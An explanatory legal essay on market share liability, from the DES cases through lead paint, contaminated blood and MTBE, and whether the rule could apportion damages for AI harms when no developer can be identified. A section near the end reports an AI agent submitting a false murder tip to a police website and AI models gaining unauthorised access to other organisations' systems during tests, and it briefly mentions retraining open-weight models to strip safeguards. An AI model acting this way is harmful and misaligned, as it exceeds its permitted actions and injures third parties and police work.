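# Market share liability and diffuse AI harms

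## The DES cases and the rule in Sindell

Market share liability is a rule of tort law for cases where nobody can tell which maker's product harmed the victim. It makes each maker pay a share of the damages that matches its share of the market. The rule comes from the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that American doctors once prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Some states adopted versions of the rule for DES, and others refused. Few writers have proposed using it against AI developers, although some AI harms pose a similar difficulty, since a victim may be able to show that an AI system did the damage but not whose system it was. How far the rule could extend depends on what originally justified it.

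### An injury without a known maker

A plaintiff in tort must ordinarily prove but-for causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without this defendant's conduct. She must show that this is more likely than not, and if a product hurt her, she must show who made it. In *Smith v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1990), a later DES case, the Supreme Court of Illinois recalled an earlier case in which it had applied this requirement strictly. A defective pin on a construction tower failed, and a metal chute fell on the plaintiff. The pin resembled the defendant's pins in colour, but several other companies made similar ones, and the plaintiff lost.

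DES put thousands of people in that plaintiff's position. British researchers invented the drug in 1937 and never patented it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began approving it to prevent miscarriage in 1947, and by the early 1950s a company could sell it without filing an application. Every maker used the same formula, and pharmacists usually filled a prescription with whatever brand they had in stock. The Supreme Court of California counted about 200 makers, while the New York Court of Appeals, in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), counted about 300, with companies entering and leaving the market throughout.

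In 1971 medical studies linked DES to a rare cancer of the vagina and cervix in the daughters of women who had taken it, and the FDA banned its use in pregnancy. The cancer takes at least ten or twelve years to appear. By the time a daughter fell ill, her mother had often forgotten the pills and the pharmacy had thrown away its records; the law required manufacturers to keep theirs for only five years. Sandra Smith, the plaintiff in the Illinois case, knew more than most daughters. Her mother's clinic had dispensed the drug as "Tab 98", a 25-milligram tablet, and Smith knew its size and colour. But the doctor and the clinic's purchasing officer were dead, and 81 companies had sold tablets of that strength at the time.

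Judith Sindell sued eleven drug companies over the DES her mother had taken. Surgeons had removed a malignant tumour from Sindell's bladder, and she had adenosis, a precancerous condition that required constant monitoring. The trial court dismissed her case because she could not name the company that made her mother's pills. Nearly all the DES cases decided earlier had ended the same way. Five companies remained in the case when it reached the California Supreme Court.

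### Why the older theories failed

Sindell's lawyers relied mainly on alternative liability, a rule from *Summers v. Tice* (1948). In that case, two hunters had carelessly fired in the plaintiff's direction, and a shot struck his eye. Nobody could tell which gun it came from. The California court shifted the burden of proof to the hunters, requiring each to show that he had not fired the shot. Neither could, so both were jointly and severally liable, meaning the plaintiff could collect the whole sum from either man, who might then seek a contribution from the other.

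The drug companies objected that this rule applies only when defendants know more than the plaintiff about what happened. The Supreme Court of California disagreed, since nothing in *Summers* suggested that the hunters knew whose shot had hit. But the court accepted the companies' argument about numbers. Every possible culprit was in court in *Summers*, while only five of about 200 companies were in court in *Sindell*. The real maker could easily be missing, so the court thought it unfair to make each of the five prove its innocence.

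Sindell also alleged concerted action, which applies when people carry out a wrongful act under a common plan. Drag racing is the usual example. The companies had relied on each other's tests and copied each other's marketing, but the court considered this ordinary imitation. Their shared formula was not evidence of a common plan either, because federal law required manufacturers to follow the formula in the official compendium of drugs. If copying competitors counted as a common plan, almost any manufacturer would be liable for its entire industry's products.

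That left industry-wide liability, which a federal court had suggested in a 1972 case about 13 children injured by blasting caps. Six companies made nearly all the caps sold in the United States and had delegated some of their safety work to a trade association, so the court reasoned that they jointly controlled the risk. Some 200 companies made DES, and Sindell did not allege that they had such an association. The FDA also controlled much of the drug's testing and labelling. The California court thought it unfair to hold a company liable for a drug it had not supplied merely because it had followed standards that the government largely set.

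### Justice Mosk's rule

Justice Stanley Mosk, writing for a 4–3 majority, went back to *Summers* but measured the odds by the companies' share of sales, since the five companies were only a small fraction of the 200 makers. Sindell asserted that Eli Lilly and five or six other firms had made 90% of all DES. If she could prove that and bring those firms to court, the chance that the real maker was absent would be only 10%.

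The plaintiff must sue enough DES makers to account for a "substantial share" of the pills that could have reached her mother. The burden of proof then shifts to the companies, and each can escape liability by proving that its product did not cause the harm, which is called exculpation. One defendant had already left Sindell's case by showing that it made no DES until after she was born. Each company that cannot prove this about its product pays a fraction of the judgment equal to its share of the market. The defendants may also bring in makers that the plaintiff did not sue.

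The rule excuses the plaintiff only from proving who made the drug. She must still prove that DES injured her and that the defendants acted wrongfully in selling it. The Supreme Court of California later held in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) that a plaintiff using the rule cannot sue for fraud, because fraud depends on what a particular company knew or intended, and market shares are no evidence of that. The products must also be fungible, meaning interchangeable between makers and equally dangerous per unit, as DES was because of its formula.

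Mosk gave several reasons for the change. Between an innocent plaintiff and negligent companies, the companies should bear the loss. They can insure against it and spread the cost, and liability gives them a reason to make safer products. His most distinctive reason was an arithmetical one from a 1978 comment in the *Fordham Law Review*. If every victim could identify the company that made the drug, a company that sold one fifth of all the DES prescribed in pregnancy would pay all the damages in about one fifth of the cases. If no victim could, it would pay one fifth of the damages in every case, which comes to about the same total. So a company may well pay a woman it never harmed, but over many cases it pays for roughly the amount of harm it did.

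### What the victim collects

Suppose a victim's damages are $1,000,000. Company A had 40% of the market, B had 25%, C had 15%, and a firm that has since dissolved had the remaining 20%. The victim sues A, B and C, and none can prove that it did not make the DES that injured her. A owes $400,000, B owes $250,000 and C owes $150,000. She receives $800,000 but not the dissolved firm's $200,000 share.

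This result assumes several liability, under which each defendant pays only its own share and the victim bears any share she cannot collect. *Sindell* had left the point open. In *Brown*, which governed at least 69 DES lawsuits, the plaintiffs asked for joint and several liability instead. Failing that, they wanted the court to inflate the shares of the companies present until these added up to the whole judgment. The three methods divide the loss very differently:

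| Method | A pays | B pays | C pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $400,000 | $250,000 | $150,000 | $800,000 |
| Inflated shares | $500,000 | $312,500 | $187,500 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several liability, where C pays first and then recovers A's and B's shares | $400,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 | $1,000,000 |

The Supreme Court of California unanimously chose several liability. Under the joint rule, C could pay more than twice its share, and it would pay everything if A and B were bankrupt. The court considered inflated shares less unjust, but they would also defeat the rule's purpose, which was to tie what a company pays to the harm its own product did.

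The Supreme Court of California had considered the meaning of "substantial share" three years earlier, in *Murphy v. E. R. Squibb & Sons, Inc.* (1985). Christine Murphy had sued a single manufacturer, Squibb, and offered to prove that it had sold 10% of the DES in the country. The court held that 10% was not a substantial share, since there was a 90% chance that another company had made the pills. It set no minimum. The *Fordham* comment had proposed 75 to 80%, but the court had declined to go that high in *Sindell*.

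Justice Otto Kaus, dissenting, saw no reason for the threshold. He argued that a company that pays only for its own share pays the same amount however many others the plaintiff sues, so their absence does not harm it. *Brown* strengthened his argument, because after that decision C would owe $150,000 whether or not A and B were in court. The court in *Brown* answered that the threshold was meant to reduce the unfairness of making companies prove their innocence. That unfairness depends on the odds that the culprit is in court, not on how much anyone pays.

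### New York abandons exculpation

Other states that accepted the basic idea changed the details. Wisconsin let juries divide the damages according to the risk each company had created, with market share as only one factor. Washington presumed that all the defendants had equal shares and let each prove that its share was smaller. Those that could not prove their shares owed the rest of the damages. In the example, if B and C proved their 25% and 15% and A had lost its records, A could owe $600,000.

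The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, faced nearly 500 DES cases and wanted a simpler rule. It used national market shares in every case and made liability several only. It also held that a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy could not escape liability by proving that the victim's mother hadn't taken its pills. If the mother remembers white pills and C made only red ones, C would pay nothing in California but would still pay $150,000 in New York.

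The court conceded that a company's payments in New York would not match the injuries it had caused there. It instead based liability on each company's overall culpability, measured by the risk the company had created for the public at large. On that view, it was "merely a windfall" for a company to escape liability because its pill was easier to recognise. Justice Milton Mollen, dissenting in part, replied that no other court with a rule of this kind had refused to release a company that could prove it had not caused the plaintiff's injury. He would have released such companies and held the others jointly and severally liable, so that the plaintiff recovered in full.

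The windfall argument is weaker than it looks, because New York kept ordinary liability for victims who can identify the maker. Suppose there are 1,000 victims with equal losses, all of whose mothers remember the colour of the pills, and C, with 15% of the market, is the only maker of red ones. C pays in full for the 150 women it injured. Under the New York rule it also pays 15% of the losses of the other 850, equivalent to about 128 more victims. With exculpation, C would pay only for the 150. Exculpation gives C a real windfall only when the evidence clears it in some cases without identifying it as the maker in others.

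### The causation objection

Justice Frank Richardson, dissenting in *Sindell*, thought the majority had abandoned the causation requirement altogether. A company with a small market share would have to pay although it was "much more likely than not" that it had played no part in the plaintiff's injury. In his view, shifting the burden of proof did not solve this, because the companies could no more disprove causation than the plaintiffs could prove it, so the plaintiffs were bound to win on the issue. He also complained that DES plaintiffs could choose among the solvent members of an industry, while a plaintiff who knows who injured her takes the risk that the wrongdoer is bankrupt. He thought the legislature should create such a remedy if the law needed one.

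*Brown* answered part of this complaint by holding that liability is several. Richardson had feared that the few companies within reach of the California courts would pay 100% of the damages, and several liability prevents that. It also means that a plaintiff who cannot identify the maker usually recovers less than one who can identify a solvent maker.

The Supreme Court of Illinois still objected to market share liability in principle when it decided *Smith*, two years after *Brown*. It knew of the California clarification but rejected the doctrine as "too great a deviation" from existing tort principles. The highest courts of Iowa and Missouri had already refused to adopt it in DES cases. In *Illinois Rejects Market Share Liability*, Zitzer and Ginsberg (1991) called the Illinois opinion thorough and thoughtful, and described the court's unwillingness to cast aside a traditional principle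 as its hallmark.

The Illinois judges also gave three reasons for not treating the rule as an extension of *Summers*. First, under alternative liability every possible culprit is a defendant, so the one who did the harm is certain to be among those who pay. In Smith's case, 63 of the 81 possible makers had never been defendants. Second, shifting the burden of proof is fair when the defendants are better placed than the plaintiff to know what happened, and the drug companies were not. Third, both hunters in *Summers* had been careless toward the man who was shot, whereas a given DES maker might have had no connection with the pills that Smith's mother took.

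Mark Geistfeld, a torts scholar at New York University, replies in *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability* (2006). He argues that alternative liability already rests on reasoning about a group of defendants, and that market share liability needs nothing more. The plaintiff in *Summers* could prove that one of the two hunters had shot him, but the odds were even, so he could not show that either one probably had. If each hunter could escape liability by blaming the other, both would go free even though the plaintiff had proved that one of them was to blame. The law therefore does not allow that defence. DES makers who blame one another are raising the same defence in a larger group.

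The objection fails in its simplest form because anyone who holds that no defendant should ever pay without individual proof of causation must also reject *Summers*, which the courts that refused market share liability generally did not want to do. *Summers* is in one respect the harsher rule, since it exposed a man who may have hit nobody to the entire judgment, whereas a DES maker pays only its share. The Illinois point about superior knowledge is also weak because, as the Supreme Court of California had noted, the hunters did not know which of them had hit the plaintiff.

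The other two differences are harder to resolve. Reasoning about a group requires proof that the group caused the harm, and when some makers are absent, that proof is probabilistic. If the defendants together sold 80% of the DES that the mother might have taken, they probably include the maker of the DES she took. That meets the ordinary standard of proof for the group, though not for any one member. If they sold only 10%, as in *Murphy*, the standard is not met even for the group. Geistfeld's argument thus supplies a reason for the "substantial share" requirement, which Kaus could not find, and suggests a natural minimum of just over half the market. It does not support Kaus's proposal to drop the threshold.

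It also does not show that every DES maker endangered the particular plaintiff, as both hunters had. A company that sold only in distant states never put her at risk. Exculpation lets such a company avoid liability, but only if it still has the records to prove where it sold. New York's rule would hold the company liable even with perfect records. The comparison with *Summers* does not support that result, because a hunter who could prove that his gun was unloaded would have owed nothing. Anyone who defends the New York version has to argue that creating a risk to the public is enough to make a company liable, regardless of who was hurt.

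## AI harms whose developer cannot be identified

The clearest proposal to use market share liability against AI developers is only a few paragraphs long. In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that existing tort law can cope with AI, and recommends market share liability for cases where a victim cannot tell which company in the industry is responsible. Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to apply it to anything but DES.

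### Lior's case for the rule

The AI industry is more concentrated than the DES industry was, and in that respect it suits market share liability better. Sindell faced about 200 possible makers, whereas a few very large companies, most of them American, dominate AI. Four or five of them could plausibly account for most of the market, so if a plaintiff sued those companies, a court would have less reason to worry that the one responsible was not among the defendants. They could also afford to pay damages. Lior adds that their models are similar, which matters because the rule requires fungible products.

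Some AI injuries may also take years to appear, as the DES cancers did. Lior's examples are gene editing done with AI and facial recognition errors that go unnoticed. Facial recognition is the better example, because a clinic that edits a patient's genes would probably keep a record of the treatment and the software used. But if a shop's cameras wrongly match a woman to a known thief, guards may follow her for years before she learns that software was involved. By then the shop may have changed suppliers and deleted its files.

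Lior argues that AI companies all bear some moral responsibility when a flawed product reaches the market, because they learn from each other's products and work to the same safety standards. This is the weakest part of the argument, because the Supreme Court of California refused to hold the DES companies liable on similar grounds. Lior's proposal can rest instead on Justice Mosk's argument that each company's payments would roughly match the harm it had done.

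Finally, she argues that the rule would encourage AI companies to document and track what they release. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can record every output, whereas drug companies in the 1950s had little chance of tracing a pill to a particular patient.

Lior also cites two earlier proposals. One would use market share liability against technology companies that create a "cyber nuisance" for their users. The other would require all makers of a type of self-driving car to share the cost of that type's unavoidable accidents. Neither seems to address the difficulty in Sindell, where the plaintiff could not identify the manufacturer. Someone injured by a self-driving car can usually find out who made it, because the car is at the scene. Dividing the cost among all the makers would work as compulsory insurance against accidents that none of them could have prevented.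 Users of online services also generally know which services they use, although they may struggle to show how much each one contributed to a cumulative harm.

### Three kinds of doubt

A diffuse AI harm is spread over many people, or is one that people can trace to AI in general but not readily to one developer's system. A court may be unsure which developer caused such a harm, who suffered it, or whether the law recognises it as an injury. Market share liability helps only with doubt about which developer caused the harm. Sindell knew she was ill, she was prepared to prove that DES was the cause, and nobody disputed that a person can sue over a tumour.

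A hypothetical case from recent scholarship on class actions illustrates doubt about who the victims are. A brokerage firm's chatbot recommends investments, and 5,000 customers buy a product that earns the firm a high profit. Statistical evidence shows that an honest chatbot would have recommended it to only 4,000 of them. The chatbot's answers vary at random, even between customers in the same circumstances, so nobody can identify the 1,000 customers it misled. One solution is to calculate what the firm owes for 1,000 victims and divide the money among all 5,000 customers, giving each 20% of a full award. If a full award is $10,000, the firm pays $10 million and each customer gets $2,000. The firm pays for the harm it did, but the real victims recover only a fifth of their losses, and the other 4,000 customers receive money even though they suffered no loss.

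The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed this kind of division for mass injury cases, such as those in which a chemical raises a town's cancer rate, but courts have mostly been unwilling to adopt it. These cases reverse the situation in *Sindell*, because the defendant is known but there is only a probability that it harmed any particular person. Market share liability wouldn't help the brokerage customers even if they also didn't know who had built the chatbot. A plaintiff must still prove that the product injured her, and each customer has only a one-in-five chance of having been misled.

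Dividing damages by market share presupposes that somebody is owed damages, which is doubtful for job losses and the degradation of public information. An employee replaced by an AI system may know exactly which system replaced her, but she has no obvious claim against its developer, because tort law does not generally compensate people for losing work to a better or cheaper alternative. If AI-written falsehoods make it harder for everyone to find reliable information, the loss is real, but it is hard to identify a person who has suffered a separate injury and could sue for it.

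### When the developer is easy to name

In the best-known lawsuits over AI injuries, the plaintiffs could easily identify the developer. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbot app. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, sued OpenAI after he killed himself. Dreyer, who writes a newsletter for personal injury lawyers, reports that a California court has consolidated more than two dozen cases against OpenAI as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". A person who talks to a chatbot usually has an account with a named company and a written record of the conversation. These are far better evidence of who made the product than a DES plaintiff's guess about which pills her mother took decades earlier.

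Victims who deal with AI through another business are only slightly worse off. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lior also discusses, the airline's chatbot promised a customer a discount, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and made Air Canada honour the promise. The customer did not need to know who had developed the model behind the chatbot. If such a customer wanted to sue the developer, the airline would know who its supplier was, and a court could order it to disclose the name.

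The identification probability, which is the chance that a victim can prove in court which developer's system caused the harm, is therefore close to 100% for most injuries that chatbots cause to their own users. It is lower when the victim did not use the system.

### Deepfakes and altered models

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people, often injure someone who never used the tool that made them, but the victim may still know which tool it was. *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026) describes *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp*, in which a woman alleges that a chatbot altered photographs to show her in sexually explicit images. Her complaint names only the chatbot's creator and does not identify the users who requested the images. Market share liability would not help her recover from those users.

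An unlabelled image on an anonymous forum is closer to *Sindell*, because any of several companies' tools might have produced it. But it might also have come from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer of such a model cannot see how people use it, so it has no record of the output. Users can also retrain the model, for example to remove its safeguards against making sexual images.

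Retraining complicates the question of who made the product. DES pills did harm in the form in which their manufacturers sold them, but an AI model can be changed after release. If a third party retrains an image model to remove its safeguards, that party may be more to blame than the original developer. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, would treat developers as manufacturers except where a third party has "substantially altered the model". Under such a rule, a victim who could not tell whether the model had been altered would not know whether any developer was liable, let alone which one.

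### The false police tip

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as browsing websites and filling in forms, can harm people who don't know that an AI system is involved. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model filled in the form as if it were someone who might have information about the killing.

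Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026) reports that the company told the police on October 7, which was 81 days after the event. The police then found the submission in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and no detective had seen it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the department criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident.

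Suppose detectives had believed the tip and arrested an innocent man. He would have had a harder problem than Sindell's, because a false tip from an AI system looks like a false tip from a person. He could not have used market share liability until he showed that an AI system had written it. Once Anthropic searched its logs, market shares were unnecessary because the logs identified the model. The rule could have applied only if he had somehow proved that an AI agent sent the tip while every developer's records remained missing or out of reach.

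Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents that follow the same pattern, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the three companies affected had noticed nothing when Anthropic disclosed the first three cases in July. Anthropic had found those cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a fourth case, from January, which came to light in August. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as serious.

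The Supreme Court of Illinois objected that the DES companies were no better placed than the plaintiff to know what had happened. As these events show, an AI developer with logs is much better placed than a stranger whom its agent has harmed, so the argument for making defendants prove their innocence is stronger for AI agents than it was for DES. But the missed fourth case shows that a developer can search in good faith and still fail to find an incident. A court should ask how complete the records were and how the company searched them before it treats "we looked and found nothing" as proof of innocence.

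### Watermarks and labels

A watermark could identify a developer even if nobody kept a log. In a text watermarking scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key determines which part of the vocabulary is favoured at each step, and the model picks favoured words slightly more often. Someone with the key can count them. If half the vocabulary is favoured, 200 words of ordinary text should contain about 100 favoured words, and a count of 140 would almost never occur by chance. The same proportion in a 20-word message is 14 favoured words, and ordinary text contains at least that many about one time in 17. A watermark can therefore be strong evidence for a long, unedited document but is weak evidence for a short entry on a web form.

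Rewriting or translating text also weakens its watermark, as Google has warned about its own, SynthID. People who run an open-weight model themselves can usually switch off watermarking because they control the software that selects the words. So although a detected watermark may point to a developer, the lack of one doesn't rule any developer out.

Investigators can also compare a text's style with the known styles of different models to estimate the probability that each company's model produced it. If the probability is 70% for company A, A is probably the source and the plaintiff may not need a special rule. If the probabilities are 45% for A, 30% for B and 25% for C, no company is more likely than not to be responsible, but these estimates would still be better evidence of the text's source than the companies' market shares. Better attribution would therefore reduce the number of cases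 that need market share liability, and would make sales figures a poorer basis for dividing damages in the rest.

Some laws require disclosure, but few would help an individual victim. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and later scheduled to take effect in August 2026, comes closest. It requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to embed hidden data naming the provider and the system, but it does not cover text. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, make large developers publish their safety measures and report critical incidents to the state. Both laws focus on catastrophic risks, so they probably would not have required a report about a false tip in a spam folder.

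### Why good logs can pay

Exculpation gives developers a reason to keep logs, as Lior hopes, but the reason is stronger for some developers than for others. Take company C from the earlier example, which has 15% of the market, and suppose that each victim loses $1,000,000. Without logs, C cannot prove its innocence and pays $150,000 in every case. With complete logs that the victims can obtain, C pays nothing when its system was not involved and the full $1,000,000 when it was. Whether C gains depends on how much of the harm its system really does:

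| C's actual share of the harm | C's average payment without logs | C's average payment with logs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| 15% | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| 30% | $150,000 | $300,000 |

Under market share liability, keeping logs saves a developer money if its system causes a smaller share of the harm than its share of the market. A developer whose system causes a larger share would do better to delete its logs. If the two shares are equal, the developer gains nothing on average from logs and still has to pay to store them. Under New York's version of the rule, even the safer developer would gain nothing, because a defendant cannot escape liability by proving that its product did not cause the plaintiff's injury.

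If C could use its logs to clear itself but victims could not obtain the logs that implicate it, C, with an average record, would pay nothing in 85% of cases and $150,000 in the other 15%, or $22,500 on average. Every developer would want to keep logs on those terms, but victims would lose most of the compensation the rule was meant to give them. A court that used the rule for AI would therefore need to order developers to hand over relevant logs and penalise those that deleted them to avoid liability.

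Keeping records also carries a wider legal risk. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026), Michael Celone and colleagues argue that the analysis a company needs to understand an AI incident also gives plaintiffs evidence that the product was defective. They think this leads companies to document too little. Market share liability would offset this effect only for developers that expected their records to clear them more often than their market share would suggest.

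### Where the law stands

It appears that no court has applied market share liability to AI and no legislature has enacted it for that purpose. Lawmakers have concentrated on making it easier for victims to sue developers they can identify. Stone explains that the AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would apply ordinary product liability standards to AI developers. A House Democrat circulated a draft with a similar aim in October 2026, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

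The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law often influence courts, is working on principles for AI liability. Its governing council approved the project in October 2024 (American Law Institute, *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Mark Geistfeld, who defended market share liability in 2006 by comparing it with *Summers*, leads the drafting. Advisers and members were due to discuss a draft on June 26, 2026 (American Law Institute, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). The council and then the full membership must approve each part. Geistfeld expects the whole project to take "easily a decade", although courts may cite the drafts sooner.

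In the same interview, a May 2026 episode of the Consumer Finance Monitor podcast titled *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, Geistfeld said that the drafters had not yet examined causation in depth and that he expects it to be among the hardest and most contentious subjects. He argued that the developer's duty to take care means nothing in practice if victims can never prove causation, but that courts should not excuse plaintiffs from proving causation just because it is difficult. He compared the problem to drugs that harm a small percentage of patients and chemicals that raise the risk of cancer. In those cases, the doubt is about whether the product injured a particular person, so they do not show whether he would use market share liability when the developer is unknown.

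The project's scope may matter more than Geistfeld's view of the rule. According to the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project covers bodily injury and property damage and leaves defamation and privacy to other projects. Anonymous deepfakes and false accusations are among the cases where the developer is most likely to be unknown, and they mostly damage privacy, reputation or liberty. Geistfeld's co-drafter, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, goes further in his own paper, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposes that developers owe a duty of care for economic and emotional injuries when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. A false murder accusation might qualify, but the person accused would still have to show whose model made it.

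## Unequal products and the measurement of market share

When a victim cannot show whose AI model harmed her, market share liability divides her damages among the companies according to their sales. Sales are a fair guide to who probably caused the harm only if every unit sold is equally dangerous. Suppose two drug companies each sell 1,000 pills, and the first company's pills injure ten people while the second's injure one. A victim who cannot identify her pill has a 10 in 11 chance of having taken the first company's, but market share liability would make each company pay half of her damages.

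Courts express this condition by requiring fungible products, but they use the word loosely. Allen Rostron, in *Beyond Market Share Liability* (2004), points out that judges may mean that different makers' versions do the same job, look the same, or carry the same risk. Products that do the same job or look alike are harder to trace to their maker, which helps explain why a victim needs the rule. Only equal risk justifies dividing damages in proportion to sales. DES pills came in many colours and sizes, but a milligram of the drug was equally dangerous whoever made it.

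Even for DES, a company's market share depended on the unit used to measure it. Larger doses carried more risk, so counting pills would have undercharged the makers of strong tablets. When nobody knew which tablets the mother had taken, Washington's courts could compare the total milligrams each company had sold.

### Lead paint

Most courts have refused to apply market share liability to lead paint. The plaintiff in the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Skipworth by Williams v. Lead Industries Ass'n, Inc.* (1997) was a girl who had been hospitalized for lead poisoning three times before she turned three. Her home dated from about 1870 and had lead paint in several places. Her guardians sued pigment manufacturers that, they said, included substantially all the companies that had supplied lead pigment for house paint between 1870 and 1977. The guardians admitted that they did not know who had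 made the pigment she swallowed or when it was applied to the walls.

The court thought that market shares would distort liability so badly that the results would be arbitrary. FindLaw's *Products Liability Report* (1999) explains that the pigments differed in chemical formula and toxicity, so a company's sales did not reflect the harm its pigment did. The period was also more than a century long, so a company might have to pay for paint applied before it entered the business or after it left.

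Better chemistry could solve only one of these problems. If experts knew how readily a child's body absorbs lead from each pigment, a court could adjust the shares, but it still would not know whether the paint was applied in 1890 or 1950. In another lead paint case that Rostron discusses, an expert dated two layers of paint to 1933–39 and 1955–69, and a federal appeals court still considered the periods too broad.

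Wisconsin took the opposite view in 2005, when its Supreme Court ruled in *Thomas ex rel. Gramling v. Mallett* that Steven Thomas could sue pigment makers, although he had already obtained a remedy from his landlords for failing to deal with the lead paint. Unequal products were less of an obstacle there because Wisconsin's rule for DES already took account of risk as well as sales. The majority also reasoned that the pigments' formulas mattered less than the lead they had in common. A dissenting justice warned that companies might pay for injuries they could not have caused, and noted that no other state applied collective liability to lead paint on similar facts.

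The dissent was right to worry, because a common ingredient shows that all the pigments were dangerous but not that they were equally dangerous, and it doesn't narrow down the date. The state legislature barred this use of the rule in 2011. According to Hamilton Consulting, the legislature tried to make the ban retroactive, but a federal appeals court held that this would violate Wisconsin's constitution. Foley's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin's "Risk-Contribution" Theory* (2021) reports that people filed about 170 lawsuits under the rule. Three went to trial in 2019 and resulted in a $6 million judgment against three companies. The appeals court reversed the judgment in April 2021, clearing one company and ordering a new trial for the other two.

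### Contaminated blood and mixed petrol

Manufacturers' products can pose equal risk even when individual units differ. Factor VIII is a clotting protein that people with haemophilia need, and manufacturers used to extract it from plasma pooled from many donors. In the early 1980s, some but not all batches carried HIV. The Supreme Court of Hawaii nevertheless applied market share liability to the manufacturers in *Smith v. Cutter Biological* (1991). A federal court in Florida did the same that year, reasoning that the companies had used virtually identical methods. A federal court in Idaho disagreed in 1994, deciding that the products were not fungible.

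The Hawaii and Florida decisions make sense if each company's product was equally likely to be infected. Only some batches were infected, and a dose from one of those could kill, but dividing liability by market share requires only that the average risk across everything a company sold be the same for each company. Similarly, an AI model can answer one question well and the next disastrously, but if all developers' models went wrong equally often, sales would still be a good guide to how likely each developer was to have caused a given harm.

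With petrol, different companies' products had physically mixed. From 1995 to 2006, companies sold petrol throughout New Hampshire that contained methyl tertiary butyl ether (MTBE), an additive that reduces exhaust emissions. MTBE that leaks into the ground spreads quickly through groundwater and resists breaking down. The state sued the oil companies, and all of them except Exxon settled before trial. The jury put the total damages at nearly $817 million and Exxon's market share at 28.94%, so the award was $236,372,644. Chief Justice Dalianis (2015) upheld the award in *The State of New Hampshire v. Exxon Mobil Corporation & a*.

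Petrol stations had mixed different suppliers' fuel in their storage tanks, and MTBE has no chemical signature that identifies its refiner. Exxon argued that for most of the period the state could have traced deliveries to particular suppliers. The trial court considered this irrelevant, since nobody could trace the chemical once it had leaked. Exxon also objected that 28.94% was its share of all petrol, not of petrol containing MTBE. The court answered that, according to the state's evidence, mixing had put some MTBE into all the petrol in New Hampshire.

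That answer is incomplete, because mixing explains why nobody could identify the source but does not equalise the amount of MTBE each supplier added. Rostron notes that in an earlier federal case about MTBE, the companies had used concentrations ranging from 2% to 15%. A supplier at the top of that range adds seven and a half times as much MTBE per gallon as one at the bottom. Measuring market share by gallons of MTBE would have been more accurate than measuring it by gallons of petrol.

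The New Hampshire courts accepted an approximation. They let the jury consider both Exxon's share of the petrol supplied in the state and its share of the petrol refined for the state, because both reflected the risk it had created. Other courts have been much stricter. One refused to treat petrol as fungible in a leukaemia case because its benzene content varied from zero to 5%, a narrower range than MTBE's.

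### Weighting sales by risk

Rostron's answer to these inconsistencies is to stop requiring equal products and adjust for their differences. He calls this proportional share liability. He sets it out in words, but it amounts to a short formula. If firm *i* sold *qᵢ* units, and each carried a risk *rᵢ* of causing the injury, then:

**firm *i*'s share = *qᵢrᵢ* ÷ (*q₁r₁* + *q₂r₂* + … + *qₙrₙ*)**

The numerator is the expected number of injuries from firm *i*'s product, and the denominator is the expected number from all firms' products. If the risks are all equal, they cancel and leave the firm's ordinary market share. An error that inflates every risk estimate by the same factor also cancels, so a court needs to know only how dangerous the products are relative to one another.

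Take the earlier example of a $1,000,000 loss, and suppose that company C's product is three times as dangerous per unit as the others:

| Firm | Market share | Relative risk | Damages by market share | Damages weighted by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1 | $400,000 | $308,000 |
| B | 25% | 1 | $250,000 | $192,000 |
| C | 15% | 3 | $150,000 | $346,000 |
| Dissolved firm | 20% | 1 | $200,000 | $154,000 |

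C sold less than half as much as A but owes more. The victim also recovers more, because less of her loss is assigned to the dissolved firm, which can no longer pay. But no firm's share can be calculated without also estimating the dissolved firm's risk.

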